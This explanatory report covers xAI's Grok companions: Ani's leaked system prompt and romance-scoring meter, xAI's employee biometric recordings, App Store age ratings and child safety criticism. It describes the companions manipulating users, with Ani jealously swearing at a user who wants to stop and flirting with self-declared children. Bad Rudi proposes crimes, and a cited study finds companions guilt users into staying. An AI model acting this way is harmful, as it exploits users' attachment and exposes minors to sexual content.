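# Grok's AI companions: the Ani character, its sexual content and the child safety criticism

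## What the Grok companions are and how they were launched in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and has since been renamed. People use Grok through a phone app, a website and the social network X. In July 2025, xAI added animated characters called companions to the phone app, each with a body, a voice and a personality. The best known is Ani, a young blonde woman in the style of Japanese anime. The character plays the user's girlfriend, and its conversations become sexual. Apple's App Store rated the app as suitable for ages 12 and up at the time, and child safety groups objected within days.

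Before xAI, Replika and Character.AI already offered AI companions, chatbots that people use more for company than for getting things done. The Independent's *Musk’s AI company testing two ‘companions’* pointed out that the character in those apps is typically a still picture and the conversation is text, whereas Grok's characters move and speak. According to Conger's 2025 New York Times report, *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, the smaller companies that allow intimate talk usually let users create their own characters, while bigger ones, such as Meta and OpenAI, had avoided sexual chatbots because of the risks to their reputations and of regulation. xAI, by contrast, wrote a sexual character itself and put it in its main app. Replika had already encountered the regulatory risk in 2023, when it blocked new users from erotic conversation after Italian regulators questioned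 whether minors could access it.

### The launch and who could use it

Musk announced the companions on X on Monday 14 July 2025, days after Grok had produced a run of antisemitic posts. Gizmodo covered the announcement in *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend*. There were two characters, Ani and a red panda named Rudi (many sources spell it Rudy). Users had to turn them on in the app's settings, using an option that kocpc's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches Grok AI virtual companion feature* (2025) names as "Enable Companions". Musk promised to make this easier within a few days and described the release as a "soft launch" to check that everything was stable; Cyber Daily, an Australian site, dates that post to 15 July.

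An xAI developer joked on X that the company had released "waifus" without a single request for them. (In anime fans' slang, a waifu is a fictional woman whom a fan treats as a wife or girlfriend.) There was demand for sexual material on Grok by the following summer, when Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relayed a report that NSFW ("not safe for work") uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That figure covers NSFW uses of Grok in general, so it doesn't measure Ani's popularity.

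Musk promoted the character personally. *'Oh, Ani!'* (Olson, 2025) describes him spending the early hours of the Wednesday after the launch posting about Ani and about Grok's climb up the app store rankings. He also shared a clip of Ani dancing in underwear, and in August predicted that the companions would "counter-intuitively" raise the birth rate. Conger's account also suggests a more ordinary motive, since xAI was behind its competitors and trying to gain ground.

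Reports from the first week contradict each other on price and access. Musk offered the companions to subscribers of SuperGrok, the paid version of Grok, which cost $30 a month. The Decoder's *Grok introduces interactive AI avatars for iOS app* also listed a SuperGrok account as a requirement. Some reports give a price of $300, but Sportskeeda's *How to get Grok Companions* explains that this is for SuperGrok Heavy, a higher tier that also included the companions. MobileSyrup, a Canadian site, gives $40, presumably in Canadian dollars.

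Although the companions officially required a subscription, at least some people who paid nothing could use them in the first days. In *Elon Musk’s AI bot adds a ridiculous anime companion with ‘NSFW’ mode*, The Verge's writer reported being able to talk to both characters on a free account. The Independent, drawing on tests by NBC News, reported that any Grok user could switch them on. At launch the feature ran only in the iPhone and iPad app. By the time of Conger's report, users also had to enter a birth year that made them over 18.

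### How Ani works

Most of the detail about how Ani works comes from leaked text. The GitHub user cyoungberg posted an undated file of the companions' settings, *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, which includes Ani's system prompt, the instructions a company gives its model before the user says anything. A second copy of the prompt, posted with a Chinese translation as *xAI Ani System Prompt*, matches it almost word for word. In launch week, Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer quoted some of the same lines in a passage reproduced in 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots*. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* later reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts, including Ani's. None of these is an official publication, but the text is very probably genuine because it surfaced through several routes. The scoring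 numbers below are less certain because they come only from cyoungberg's file.

The prompt begins with harmless biographical details. Ani is 22, comes from a tiny town, dresses in a goth style, is secretly a bit of a nerd and grew up with a small dog named Dominus. Further down, xAI instructs the model to act as a girlfriend who is "CRAZY IN LOVE", in a codependent relationship with the user, and extremely jealous and possessive, and to shout expletives when jealous. xAI also tells it to talk like a loving girlfriend, never like an assistant, and to avoid asking whether the user is comfortable with a topic, on the grounds that such questions feel unnatural. The model is also instructed to be sexually explicit and to take the initiative most of the time.

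Several processes then run alongside the conversation. One generates Ani's reply, which the app speaks aloud. Another checks the exchange for requests to move and triggers the matching animation: a spin, a dance, a step closer, a change of clothes, or one of seven emotions from shyness to frustration. A third checks whether the conversation has moved to a new place and, if so, writes a description that other models use to make a background picture and ambient sound. The last is a "romance meter", a model call that adds or subtracts points based on how the user is treating Ani.

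The affection score on this meter runs from 0 to 100 in five stages: zero (0 to 5), neutral (6 to 35), interested (36 to 60), attracted (61 to 75) and intimate (76 to 100). Ani's voice changes with each stage. She sounds downhearted in the zero stage and happy and curious in the neutral stage, while the instructions for the intimate stage call for a seductive voice and openness to sexual topics. The neutral, interested and intimate stages each have their own grading scheme.

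| What the user does | Neutral | Interested | Intimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says hello | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes ordinary conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is creative, kind and curious about Ani | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Opens up about their own life and hardships | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Makes a light romantic comment | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Makes a sexual compliment or raises a sexual topic | no separate rule | no separate rule | +5 to +10 |
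| Is "inappropriate" for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | no such rule |
| Is rude | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −5 to −10 |

A user who turned on the setting in July 2025 and picked Ani heard soft jazz and saw hearts float up the screen. The character said the two hadn't met and asked for a name. Buttons suggested activities such as a trip to a jazz bar, a quiz or watching the stars. Chatting alone barely moved the user's score, but flattery and romance raised it quickly. A user starting from 6 points could reach the intimate stage with seven romantic remarks if each earned the maximum. Telling Ani about one's hardships and dreams also earned points, so the scoring rewarded users for disclosing private things to a company's chatbot. Asking for a dance or a spin earned nothing.

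Changing Ani's outfit has its own threshold. One button has a heart and the label "LVL 3", and a user who presses it too early hears that the two of them need to reach level 3 first. In cyoungberg's file, the button unlocks at 200 experience points. The affection score stops at 100, so the 200 must be a different count, perhaps a running total of everything the user has earned, which would mean twenty remarks at ten points each. Once unlocked, the button asks Ani to change outfit, and she switches from the black dress to lingerie. The press called this NSFW mode. Cyber Daily also put it at level 3, but the fan site behind Tech Dev Notes' *Ani* lists level 5. That page includes six outfits and a phone number for calling Ani, so it probably describes a later version of the app, and xAI may have raised the threshold by then.

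The levels don't seem to keep sexual talk away from new users. The outfit is the only thing that the file firmly locks. The instruction to be explicit and take the initiative is in the basic prompt, with no condition attached. It also appears in the second copy of the prompt, which was captured at an early point, when Ani was still in the dress and using the happy, curious voice of the neutral stage. Early on, then, a user could lose points on the romance meter for the kind of talk that Ani was instructed to start. In 9to5Mac's description, the explicit conversation came "after a while", so the model evidently did not always act on the instruction at once.

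A married man whom Conger identifies as Carlos described encountering this jealousy. He had been talking to Ani four or five times a day and came to regret the sexual conversations. When he told Ani that he was married and wanted no more intimacy, the character swore at him and expressed jealousy. Reasoning with the character that it was an AI and this was real life did not help. He deleted his chat history in August. This is one man's recollection, but it closely matches what xAI had written into the prompt.

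### Good Rudi and Bad Rudi

The red panda comes in two versions. Good Rudi, the default, is a storyteller for children. Its prompt has the model speak as if to a child, ask what kind of story the listener wants, and make it last at least five to ten minutes while the child chooses what the characters look like and where the plot goes. Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* describes cute bedtime stories in a whispery voice that its reviewer found creepy.

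Bad Rudi is the same animal with a different prompt, and users had to opt in a second time to get it. xAI instructed it to be as vulgar as possible, insult users from the first moment, mock their appearance, change mood wildly and propose outrageous schemes. In NBC News tests summarised by The Independent, it proposed overthrowing the Pope and stealing a yacht in California. It also insulted Newton, then suggested crimes they could commit together. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* described it as "crime-positive".

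Bad Rudi's prompt includes a passage mocking poor people for not simply stealing a yacht. If that passage was already there in July, the character was following its prompt when it made the yacht suggestion NBC News recorded. In cyoungberg's file, Bad Rudi also has the same backgrounds as Good Rudi, in the style of children's illustrations, and the same music, meant to suit "playful children’s scenes". The two characters differ almost entirely in their names, voices and prompts.

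xAI may have later toned Bad Rudi down, but the evidence is thin. Corenexis, a minor technology blog, says this happened "after moderation feedback", and a user review on the App Store mentions a change of personality that the reviewer could understand. Neither gives a date. Any softening was partial. *Grok and @grok on X*, a later review by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates apps and media for families, reports that Bad Rudi still discusses "a range of objectionable behaviors" on the adult version of the app.

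### The companions that came afterwards

At launch, xAI was already developing more characters, including an anime man called Chad, according to The Decoder and MobileSyrup. The male companion it released was Valentine, which Musk modeled on Edward Cullen from *Twilight* and Christian Grey from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, according to IBTimes UK. In August 2025, Social Media Today counted four companions: Ani, the two Rudis and Valentine. Mika, another female companion, is not in that count, so she must have come later.

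Valentine has shaggy hair and a vaguely British accent, and says it is about 27. Like Ani, it awards points for long conversations, sharing hopes and dreams, and remembering earlier topics, and it flirts with users of any gender. Users told Conger that Valentine is slower to turn to sex and tells stories of its travels instead. One of them, Vivian, talked to it every day, sometimes for hours, and said it had made her happier and got her writing poetry again. In Grok's App Store listing, xAI recommends Valentine for soulful conversation and promises that Ani will blush and send hearts as the bond with the user grows.

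## The recording of staff faces and voices from April 2025

In April 2025, three months before the companions launched, xAI began a confidential programme called Project Skippy to record its own employees' faces and voices. Most of those recorded were "AI tutors", staff who train Grok through tasks such as rating its answers. Nearly everything public about the programme comes from two investigations. Business Insider published the first in July 2025, about a week after Ani appeared, drawing on internal documents and Slack messages. The Wall Street Journal published the second in November, drawing on a recording of a staff meeting. Many other outlets retold the Journal's story, and some claimed more than its evidence supports.

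### What the recordings involved

*xAI workers balked over training request to help “give Grok a face”* (Belanger, 2025), published by the technology site Ars Technica, summarised Business Insider's findings. More than 200 employees recorded conversations of 15 to 30 minutes. In each pair, one person posed as a Grok user and the other as the "host", presumably the part Grok would play. xAI advised them to keep eye contact, never give one-word answers and always ask a follow-up question.

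xAI also supplied scripts meant to draw out particular facial expressions. Some suggested topics were oddly personal for a work task, such as how the other person secretly manipulates people to get their way, or whether they would ever date someone with children. The company asked for "imperfect data" because it expected that a model trained only on crystal-clear video would handle a narrower range of expressions.

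xAI gave staff more than one reason for all this. In an internal document it described the goal as getting Grok to recognise and analyse facial movements, including how people talk, how they react to others and how they express themselves in different conditions. That describes software that can read a person's face. But xAI also told employees that they would help "give Grok a face", which suggests software that has one. The distinction matters for the question of whether the recordings went into Ani.

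### The consent form and the right to refuse

xAI asked the tutors to sign a release form. According to The Verge's *xAI used employee biometric data to train Elon Musk’s AI girlfriend*, the form gave the company a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free license" to their faces and voices, which covered copying them and passing them on as well as using them. A perpetual licence has no end date, so this one would presumably outlast the person's employment. "Royalty-free" means that xAI owes nothing for later uses, and "sub-licensable" means that it can pass the same rights on to other companies. The one term in the employee's favour is "non-exclusive", which leaves people free to license their own face to someone else.

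xAI described much narrower plans to staff. It said it would use the videos "solely" for training, would not share them outside the company and would not create a digital version of anyone. None of the published accounts places these promises in the form. If they weren't in it, xAI kept a legal right to do things it had told employees it wouldn't. A lead engineer also said at an introductory meeting that the company "might eventually use" the facial data to build "avatars of people". An avatar that blended many faces might not break the promise about digital versions, but employees would have had to trust xAI on that.

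Lily Lim, an xAI lawyer, explained the data collection at the meeting the Journal heard. She had joined xAI in late 2024 from the industrial conglomerate Fortive and later became its head of legal affairs, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Names Former Rocket Scientist New Legal Affairs Head*. Around the time it hired her, xAI also took on a privacy consultant and an employment lawyer. With that much legal help, the company probably knew how broad the form was.

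The two investigations seem to disagree about whether employees had a choice. Business Insider found that some employees confirmed on Slack that they had opted out, and that they were too "uneasy" to give xAI perpetual access to their data. In this account, the roughly 200 people who made recordings were those who did not opt out.

In the Journal's recording, one employee asked the project leader to state for the record whether there was "some option to opt out", according to The Hans India's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces Backlash Over Biometric Data Use*. The leader replied that people with concerns could reach the contacts listed on the second slide. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* instead reports that several employees asked how to reverse a decision to share their data. Both versions could be accurate. Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly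 Compelled to Give Biometric Data* reports that xAI asked tutors to sign the form before the meeting, so some people in the room may have already signed and others not.

A week later xAI sent the tutors a notice titled "AI Tutor's Role in Advancing xAI's Mission". It said they "will actively participate in gathering or providing data", gave audio recordings and video sessions as examples, and called such data "a job requirement".

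These findings are compatible. The refusals that Business Insider found may have come before the notice, or xAI may have let a few people refuse while telling everyone that recording was part of the job. The quoted parts of the notice cover tutors' data work in general and don't mention Skippy, so a tutor who had already refused would have had to guess whether the notice applied to that project. xAI is not known to have dismissed anyone for refusing.

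The Daily Beast's *Musk Ordered Staff to Hand Over Biometric Data* goes too far in claiming that Musk "forced" his staff to take part. Some of them didn't, and in the Journal's account a lawyer and a project leader made the demand. Musk's reported role was overseeing Ani's development. But it would also be wrong to call participation "voluntary". Employees asked whether they could refuse, got no answer, and then read that recording was a job requirement. Most people in that position would reasonably conclude that they could lose their job for refusing.

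### Whether the recordings trained Ani

In July, it was unclear from Business Insider's documents whether the recordings had helped to train Ani or Rudi. The closest thing to a link was the engineer's remark that xAI might later make avatars of people.

The Journal had stronger evidence, a recording in which Lim told employees that xAI was developing avatars for Grok users to talk to and needed biometric data (here, faces and voices) to teach the avatars to act and appear like human beings in conversation. Three months later, xAI released avatars that Grok users could talk to. The Journal also treated the use of the data as established, referring to employees "whose biometric data was used to train the avatars".

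Later retellings narrowed this to Ani. For example, the Express Tribune's *xAI reportedly collected employee biometric data to develop Ani Grok chatbot* (2025) says xAI aimed to make Ani's voice and facial expressions more realistic. Lim doesn't mention Ani in the remarks the press has quoted. Those remarks also describe what xAI planned to do in April, and the company could have then left the data unused or used it for a different product.

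There is some reason to doubt that the recordings contributed much to Ani. She is a cartoon, and her movements come from a small set of ready-made animations. Video of two colleagues talking seems better suited to creating realistic human avatars, which the engineer described, or to training Grok to interpret facial expressions. But xAI could have used the footage to make Ani's animations, and the voice recordings to develop the characters' speech. Outsiders can't check this because xAI hasn't published what it trained the companions on. No employee is known to have recognised their own face or voice in Ani.

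xAI probably collected the data with talking avatars in mind, and the Journal's reporting supports the claim that xAI used the data to build them. The more specific claim in many headlines, that xAI used employees' faces to train Ani, is plausible but unproven.

### What employees were afraid of

Dozens of employees raised concerns about Skippy, and many objected outright. Some who refused to sign worried that xAI could make their likeness say things they had never said. The Journal's sources similarly feared deepfakes, which are fabricated videos of real people, and worried that xAI might sell their faces to other companies. These worries were sensible, because the licence had no end date and xAI could charge other companies for sub-licensing an employee's face.

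Belanger also raised the risk that the data could be stolen. X, which had just become part of xAI, had recently suffered what Musk called a "massive" cyberattack. Stolen face data can be used for identity theft or surveillance, and people can't change their faces as they would a password.

The objection that got the most attention in November was to Ani's sexual character. According to the Journal passage that The Daily Beast quotes, some employees disliked how sexual Ani's answers to ordinary questions were and how she resembled a stock love interest from Japanese anime. Disliking the product isn't quite the same as fearing that people would associate them with it, although an employee could easily have felt both.

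It is also unclear when this unease began. The Hans India reports that staff grew uncomfortable while Ani was still in development, but the quoted passage gives no date. Lim spoke to employees in April about avatars in general, and nothing in the published quotations suggests she told them that one would be a sexual girlfriend. If she didn't, the people who signed that spring did so without knowing something many of them would have cared about. Belanger thought that Grok's antisemitic posts and a reported plan to hire an engineer for "AI-powered anime girls" had probably added to the discomfort. The posts date from July, so they can't explain a refusal in April, though they may well have made people regret signing.

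xAI made other uncomfortable demands of the tutors besides Skippy. It asked them to open personal accounts with competitors, including OpenAI, and collect examples of how those companies' models responded to certain prompts. Gizmodo noted that this might break the competitors' terms of service. In September 2025, Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025) described how xAI workers also reviewed sexual material connected with Grok's more provocative features.

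### xAI's response and what happened afterwards

xAI has not publicly answered the specific claims. It did not reply to Ars Technica in July. In November, Gizmodo attributed the words "Legacy Media Lies" to a company spokesperson, but when The Daily Beast asked for comment, the same three words arrived within seconds as an automated message. The news summary site behind Particle.news' *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train ‘Ani’* put in its headline that the company "denies" the claim, and its only basis was this stock reply. An automatic response to any journalist's email isn't a denial of anything in particular. xAI has not disputed that the meeting took place, or the wording of the form or the notice.

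No lawsuit or official investigation over the Skippy recordings had come to light by early December 2026. Several US states have strict laws on biometric data. Illinois, according to the National Law Review, requires companies to give written notice and get explicit consent before collecting data such as voiceprints, and to publish a policy on how long they keep the data and when they destroy it. Tutors who signed the forms would find it harder to bring a case about consent.

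A Grok user has sued the company under the Illinois law. In October 2026 Cesar Padilla accused it of collecting and keeping faceprints without written consent, after he had uploaded selfies and asked Grok for images such as a professional headshot, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* describes the case as a proposed class action in federal court on behalf of people who uploaded photographs of their faces. Padilla's central complaint is that he never gave written consent, so his argument would not easily apply to the tutors.

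Two other disputes involve xAI staff but not the recordings. In *xAI Tax Return Payment Investigation* (2026), a law firm announced that it was looking into xAI's collection of employees' tax returns to train Grok. xAI had allegedly promised $420 or some other payment for the returns. The firm wanted to know who would have access to them and whether employees had any real chance to withdraw consent. Tutors had put much the same question to the Skippy project leader a year earlier. The notice is an invitation to possible clients, and no lawsuit is known to have followed. The other dispute is a lawsuit in California by an engineer named Devin Kim, who says xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok's safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

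In August 2026 Musk announced a far larger use of employees' data. He told SpaceX staff that the company would train Grok on the "sum total" of its information, including their own work, according to *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026). Musk said this would make them "the parents of the AI". Four months earlier Meta had begun recording its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train AI agents, and about 1,600 of them signed a petition against it. Meta named the kinds of data it was collecting and said it would not use them in performance reviews, whereas SpaceX had given no comparable account of what it would collect or how it would handle it.

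## The age rating and the first child safety objections, July to October 2025

xAI's tutors complained inside the company, but critics publicly raised concerns about children within days of Ani's launch. Many of these concerns started with Grok's 12+ age rating on the App Store. Critics asked how an app with a sexual character had got that rating, and what would stop a child who downloaded it from talking to Ani.

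### Why Grok's rating was 12+

Developers fill in a questionnaire about how often their app contains various kinds of content, and Apple translates the answers into an age rating, according to Apple's *Set an app age rating*. The 12+ rating on Grok's page therefore reflected what xAI had declared.

In August 2025, a month after the launch, xAI's *Grok* listing had three content labels, all at the lowest level ("infrequent/mild"). Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* gives the minimum age for each label under both the age bands in force at the time and those that replaced them.

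| Content | Did xAI declare it? | Old bands | New bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrequent mature or suggestive themes | Yes | 9+ | 9+ |
| Infrequent profanity or crude humour | Yes | 9+ | 9+ |
| Infrequent medical or treatment information | Yes | 12+ | 13+ |
| Infrequent sexual content or nudity | No | 12+ | 13+ |
| Frequent mature or suggestive themes | No | 17+ | 16+ |
| Frequent sexual content or nudity | No | 17+ | 18+ |
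| Graphic sexual content | No | Banned | Banned |

Grok was rated 12+ only because xAI had declared that it contained occasional medical information. xAI's answers about suggestive themes and swearing alone would have led to a 9+ rating. The company declared no sexual content, although the same page advertised Ani.

Apple's guideline 1.1.4 also bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material" in apps of any age rating, which it defines as explicit descriptions or displays of sexual activity intended to arouse. 9to5Mac quoted this rule alongside a test by Casey Newton of Platformer, who found Ani "more than willing" to describe virtual sex, including bondage. Such descriptions look very much like what the guideline bans, and they are hard to reconcile with the labels xAI had chosen. One journalist's test can't show how often such conversations happened, but xAI had instructed the model to be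 sexually explicit, so Newton's experience was probably not unusual.

Apple had enforced its rules on sexual material before. 9to5Mac noted that the company had temporarily removed Tumblr over child pornography and cracked down on adult content in Reddit apps. There is no sign that it took similar action against Grok that summer. Desmarais's *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend*, published by Euronews, reports that Apple and Google did not immediately reply when asked whether the companions would change Grok's ratings. In mid-September, xAI's listing still had the same 12+ rating and three labels.

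### How 12+ became 13+

Grok's rating later rose to 13+, almost certainly because Apple changed its rating system rather than because it reassessed the app. In late July 2025, Apple announced that it was dropping the 12+ and 17+ bands and adding 13+, 16+ and 18+. According to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings* (2025), Apple reassigned every existing app using the answers developers had already given. MacTech's *Apple updates age ratings in its various app stores* (2025) quotes Apple as saying the ratings had been "automatically updated". Under the new definitions, xAI's three old answers produce a 13+ rating, again because of the medical label.

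The new age bands were due to appear to the public that autumn, with the release of iOS 26. In January 2026, Common Sense Media recorded the 13+ rating and a Teen rating on Google's store.

Apple told developers to take AI assistants and chatbots into account when answering its age-rating questions, as 9to5Mac reported, and gave them until 31 January 2026 to complete a longer questionnaire. By mid-2026, xAI's App Store listing showed 16+. The label for mature or suggestive themes had gone from infrequent to frequent, and "infrequent" sexual content or nudity had appeared for the first time, so this time xAI's answers had changed, not only Apple's age bands. Protect Young Eyes' *Grok App Review* also gives the rating as 16+ for Apple, and still Teen for Google.

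Apple has since added a question for developers that closely fits Ani. According to a notice on the same page as Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, developers must declare any virtual companion that "engages a user in sexual or romantic content" from 16 November 2026. Apps with one are rated at least 18+, and developers must answer the question for every app by 12 January 2027. By 23 November, Grok's App Store description no longer mentioned the companions, though that doesn't show that xAI had removed them from the app.

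### Kids Mode and the first tests by journalists

xAI's own terms set a minimum age of 13 and required parental permission for users aged 13 to 17. The App Store rating therefore admitted 12-year-olds whom xAI's terms excluded. For younger users, the app had Kids Mode, a setting that parents could turn on to limit what a child saw and heard.

The claim that children could reach Ani even in Kids Mode appeared in a TIME report, which Inbox.lv republished. According to TIME, "at least one user" could still talk to Ani after turning on Kids Mode and disabling NSFW content, though Bad Rudi became much milder. The Christian Post's *NCOSE demands Elon Musk's X remove Grok's 'pornified' AI companion* quotes more of what appears to be the same user's account. The user said the characters refused to play along when the user claimed to be underage or asked Ani to be underage, but did not think the limits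 were foolproof. This account does not establish that Ani was sexually explicit with a child in Kids Mode.

xAI may have fixed this within weeks. Henrys, in *'I'm feeling spicy'*, a report for the British radio station LBC later that summer, found that turning on the child safety option made Ani inaccessible. It is also possible that the two testers used different versions of the app or different settings.

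Journalists found that, outside Kids Mode, Ani kept flirting after they told it they were children. Parmy Olson, in the column that TechCentral republished, restarted the character and introduced herself as a boy in second grade, about seven or eight years old, but the flirting continued. Henrys used an adult birth year, then told Ani that the user was 12. The character declined a direct request for sex, and at one point replied that its guidelines ruled out such talk with a 12-year-old, then reset. But the conversation could continue afterwards with the stated age still in its memory, and Ani responded warmly to the supposed child's romantic interest. The safeguards limited how explicit Ani became with a self-declared child, but did not stop it from playing that child's girlfriend.

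Many teenagers were already using AI companions. The Christian Post cited a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers from April and May 2025, in which 72% had used them and 52% used them at least a few times a month. About a third found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to real friends. The survey took place before Ani existed, so it measures only her potential audience. 9to5Mac was concerned that vulnerable young people form strong attachments to such characters, and cited a 14-year-old who died by suicide after falling in love with a Character.AI chatbot.

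### NCOSE's claims about Ani

The most persistent critic was the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US group that dates from 1962. It campaigns against pornography, child sexual abuse, prostitution and sex trafficking, and leads a coalition of more than 300 organisations. Its objections to Ani always extended beyond child safety. In its first statement, Haley McNamara, then a senior vice president, asked X to remove the character altogether because it "perpetuates" the sexual objectification of girls and women. The group made several claims, some much better supported by evidence than others.

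One objection is that Ani looks like a child. NCOSE's *X's Track Record of Perpetuating Sexual Exploitation* (2025) calls the character "childlike", and the only evidence for this is the drawing. Ani has huge eyes and pigtails, but these are common in anime, and Olson also described an exaggerated hourglass figure. People will reasonably disagree about how old the drawing looks. xAI's prompt gives the character's age as 22, but that can't settle the question.

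NCOSE's more serious claim is that Ani described itself as a child in a sexual conversation. McNamara said this happened "with minimal testing", and that the character also expressed arousal at a violent act. According to Desmarais, one NCOSE employee ran the test without turning on NSFW mode. NCOSE's *The Danger of Grok’s New AI Companions*, the web page for a podcast episode, refers to "getting the bot to describe itself as a young child", which suggests the tester steered the conversation that way.

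NCOSE's press statements of July and October do not reproduce the conversation or give the number of attempts. Its petition quotes some child-like physical descriptions, which Henrys says appeared near sexual scenarios. Daily Citizen's *A.I. Company Releases Sexually-Explicit Chatbot*, from the Christian organisation Focus on the Family, mentions several other users' unsettling experiences, but the only one it describes concerned fetishes, not children.

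The user who tried Kids Mode got a refusal on the same point, but the NCOSE employee may not have been in that mode, so both accounts can be true. NCOSE's claim is credible as a report of one conversation. It suggests that the model could produce such material without NSFW mode, but doesn't show how readily it would. NCOSE also warned that people could use Ani to act out sexual fantasies involving children, which is a reasonable inference from the test.

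### Whether the app checked ages

In July, McNamara said that there was "no age verification" to keep children away from Ani. The podcast page said "no meaningful age verification", which proved more accurate. By the time of the LBC test, the app asked for a year of birth and blocked anyone whose answer put them under 13. In October, Conger said the minimum age for the companions was 18, so xAI may have raised it in between.

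Asking for a birth year is a very weak form of age assurance, which means any method of finding out how old a user is, because a child can enter a different year. NCOSE's *X Must Add Stringent Age Verification*, published on 7 October 2025, called for a stricter check but did not specify a method. It also supported the A.I. LEAD Act, a US bill that would treat AI systems as products so that companies could be liable for harm their systems cause. A later NCOSE statement, *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots*, went further and asked companies to restrict minors' use of chatbots until they could prove their products safe.

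The Euronews article reports that "Grok said" NSFW mode would not be available to children because it "requires explicit user commands to unlock" and also requires age authentication. This was the chatbot's answer to a question about Ani, not an official reply from xAI. A chatbot can describe its own app plausibly but wrongly, so the answer is poor evidence that any age check existed. The claim about user commands is also misleading because, although users did have to unlock the lingerie, xAI had instructed the model in its prompt to start sexual talk itself.

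xAI did not respond to LBC or the New York Times, or immediately to TIME, and X did not respond to The Christian Post. The nearest thing to an official position was a page of frequently asked questions on xAI's website, which Inbox.lv's copy of the TIME report quotes. There xAI acknowledged that Grok was not "appropriate for all ages" and might produce "sexual situations" if users chose certain features or used suggestive language. This is an odd thing to tell customers while declaring no sexual content to Apple.

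A further defence is that users had to turn the companions on in the settings. This would have kept a child from coming across Ani by accident, but it would not have stopped a 12-year-old who had heard about the character and wanted to try it.

### Baby Grok

On the weekend after the launch, Musk announced a separate product for children called "Baby Grok", which he described as "an app dedicated to kid-friendly content". His post, reproduced in The Daily Beast's *Prolific Procreator Elon Musk Announces AI App for Kids*, gave no release date or other details. The Christian Post's *X's kid-friendly app raises doubts after 'pornified' AI chatbot* cites a Fox Business report that the simplified chatbot would offer "safe and educational" conversation.

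NCOSE replied on 22 July that X should abandon Baby Grok. McNamara called the idea "ridiculous" so soon after the release of a sexual chatbot that children could access, and said that X had no record of prioritising child safety. Before it would trust the company, NCOSE wanted Ani removed and pornography banned from X. Nobody outside the company had seen Baby Grok, so NCOSE was objecting to who was making it rather than how it would work.

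A separate app could have fixed the problem of having Good Rudi's stories for children in the same app as Ani's sexual conversations. But it would have done little for older children, who were more likely to want the main app.

### Harm to adults, and the adults who value companions

NCOSE argues that sexual chatbots are bad for adults too. In October, McNamara warned of dependence, anxiety, depression and distorted views of real relationships, and said there were already reports of psychosis and self-harm. The only research in the statement is a finding by "Harvard researchers" that AI companions often use emotionally manipulative tactics to keep people engaged.

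This matches a working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. The researchers had a language model play the user in 1,200 short chats across six companion apps and say goodbye at the end of each. In 37% of cases, the companion replied with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased people's activity in the chat after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People kept chatting because of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and the same tactics made them more inclined to stop using the app.

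The six apps were PolyBuzz, Character.ai, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish, so the study did not cover Grok. It measured how long people stayed in a conversation, not whether they became dependent or ill. NCOSE's sentence about the study is accurate because it refers to companions in general, but it is not evidence about Ani. The better reason to expect similar behaviour from Ani is that xAI instructed the model to be possessive and jealous. In launch week, Boaz Barak, who works at xAI's competitor OpenAI, wrote that the companions took existing problems of emotional dependence and tried "to amplify them".

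Musk sees the effect on adults differently. According to Conger's New York Times report of October 2025, he has said that the companions will help people strengthen their real-world connections and counter population decline, which he fears could lead to the collapse of civilisation. His prediction of a higher birth rate is part of this argument, but Conger's report gives no evidence for it. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology, told Conger that companies have a commercial motive, because they know that emotional attachment brings "more engagement and more market share".

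The better defence of companions comes from people who use or make them. Conger spoke to Vivian, who credited Valentine with making her happier, and to Diego Garrido, who talked to Ani every day because he wanted to help Musk improve the technology. Garrido also gave feedback in a private group chat with xAI employees. One App Store reviewer described typing chess moves and playing Dungeons & Dragons with Ani, and liked that the character could look things up, but warned that Ani was for adults. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier research, some of it by De Freitas, in which talking to AI companions reduced loneliness.

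Alex Cardinell, who founded the rival companion app Nomi AI, told Conger that many of his users are divorced or widowed, and that people who use a companion for romance also talk to it about other things. He considers a companion a safer way to explore sexual desires than meeting someone in person, because a user can withdraw consent "by just closing the app". Cardinell sells such a product, and De Freitas and colleagues found that companions often make leaving harder than he suggests. Still, these are real benefits for some adults, and the ban on Ani that NCOSE wanted would remove them.

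A UK government spokesperson told LBC that adults may choose to interact with an online girlfriend but that no child should have access to an erotic chatbot. Even for adults, Cardinell's company blocks some extreme material and keeps conversations to roughly what the dating app Tinder would allow. Users told Conger that Grok's companions lacked some of the limits that other makers of sexual chatbots impose.

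## Tests with teenage accounts and official action, late 2025 to December 2026

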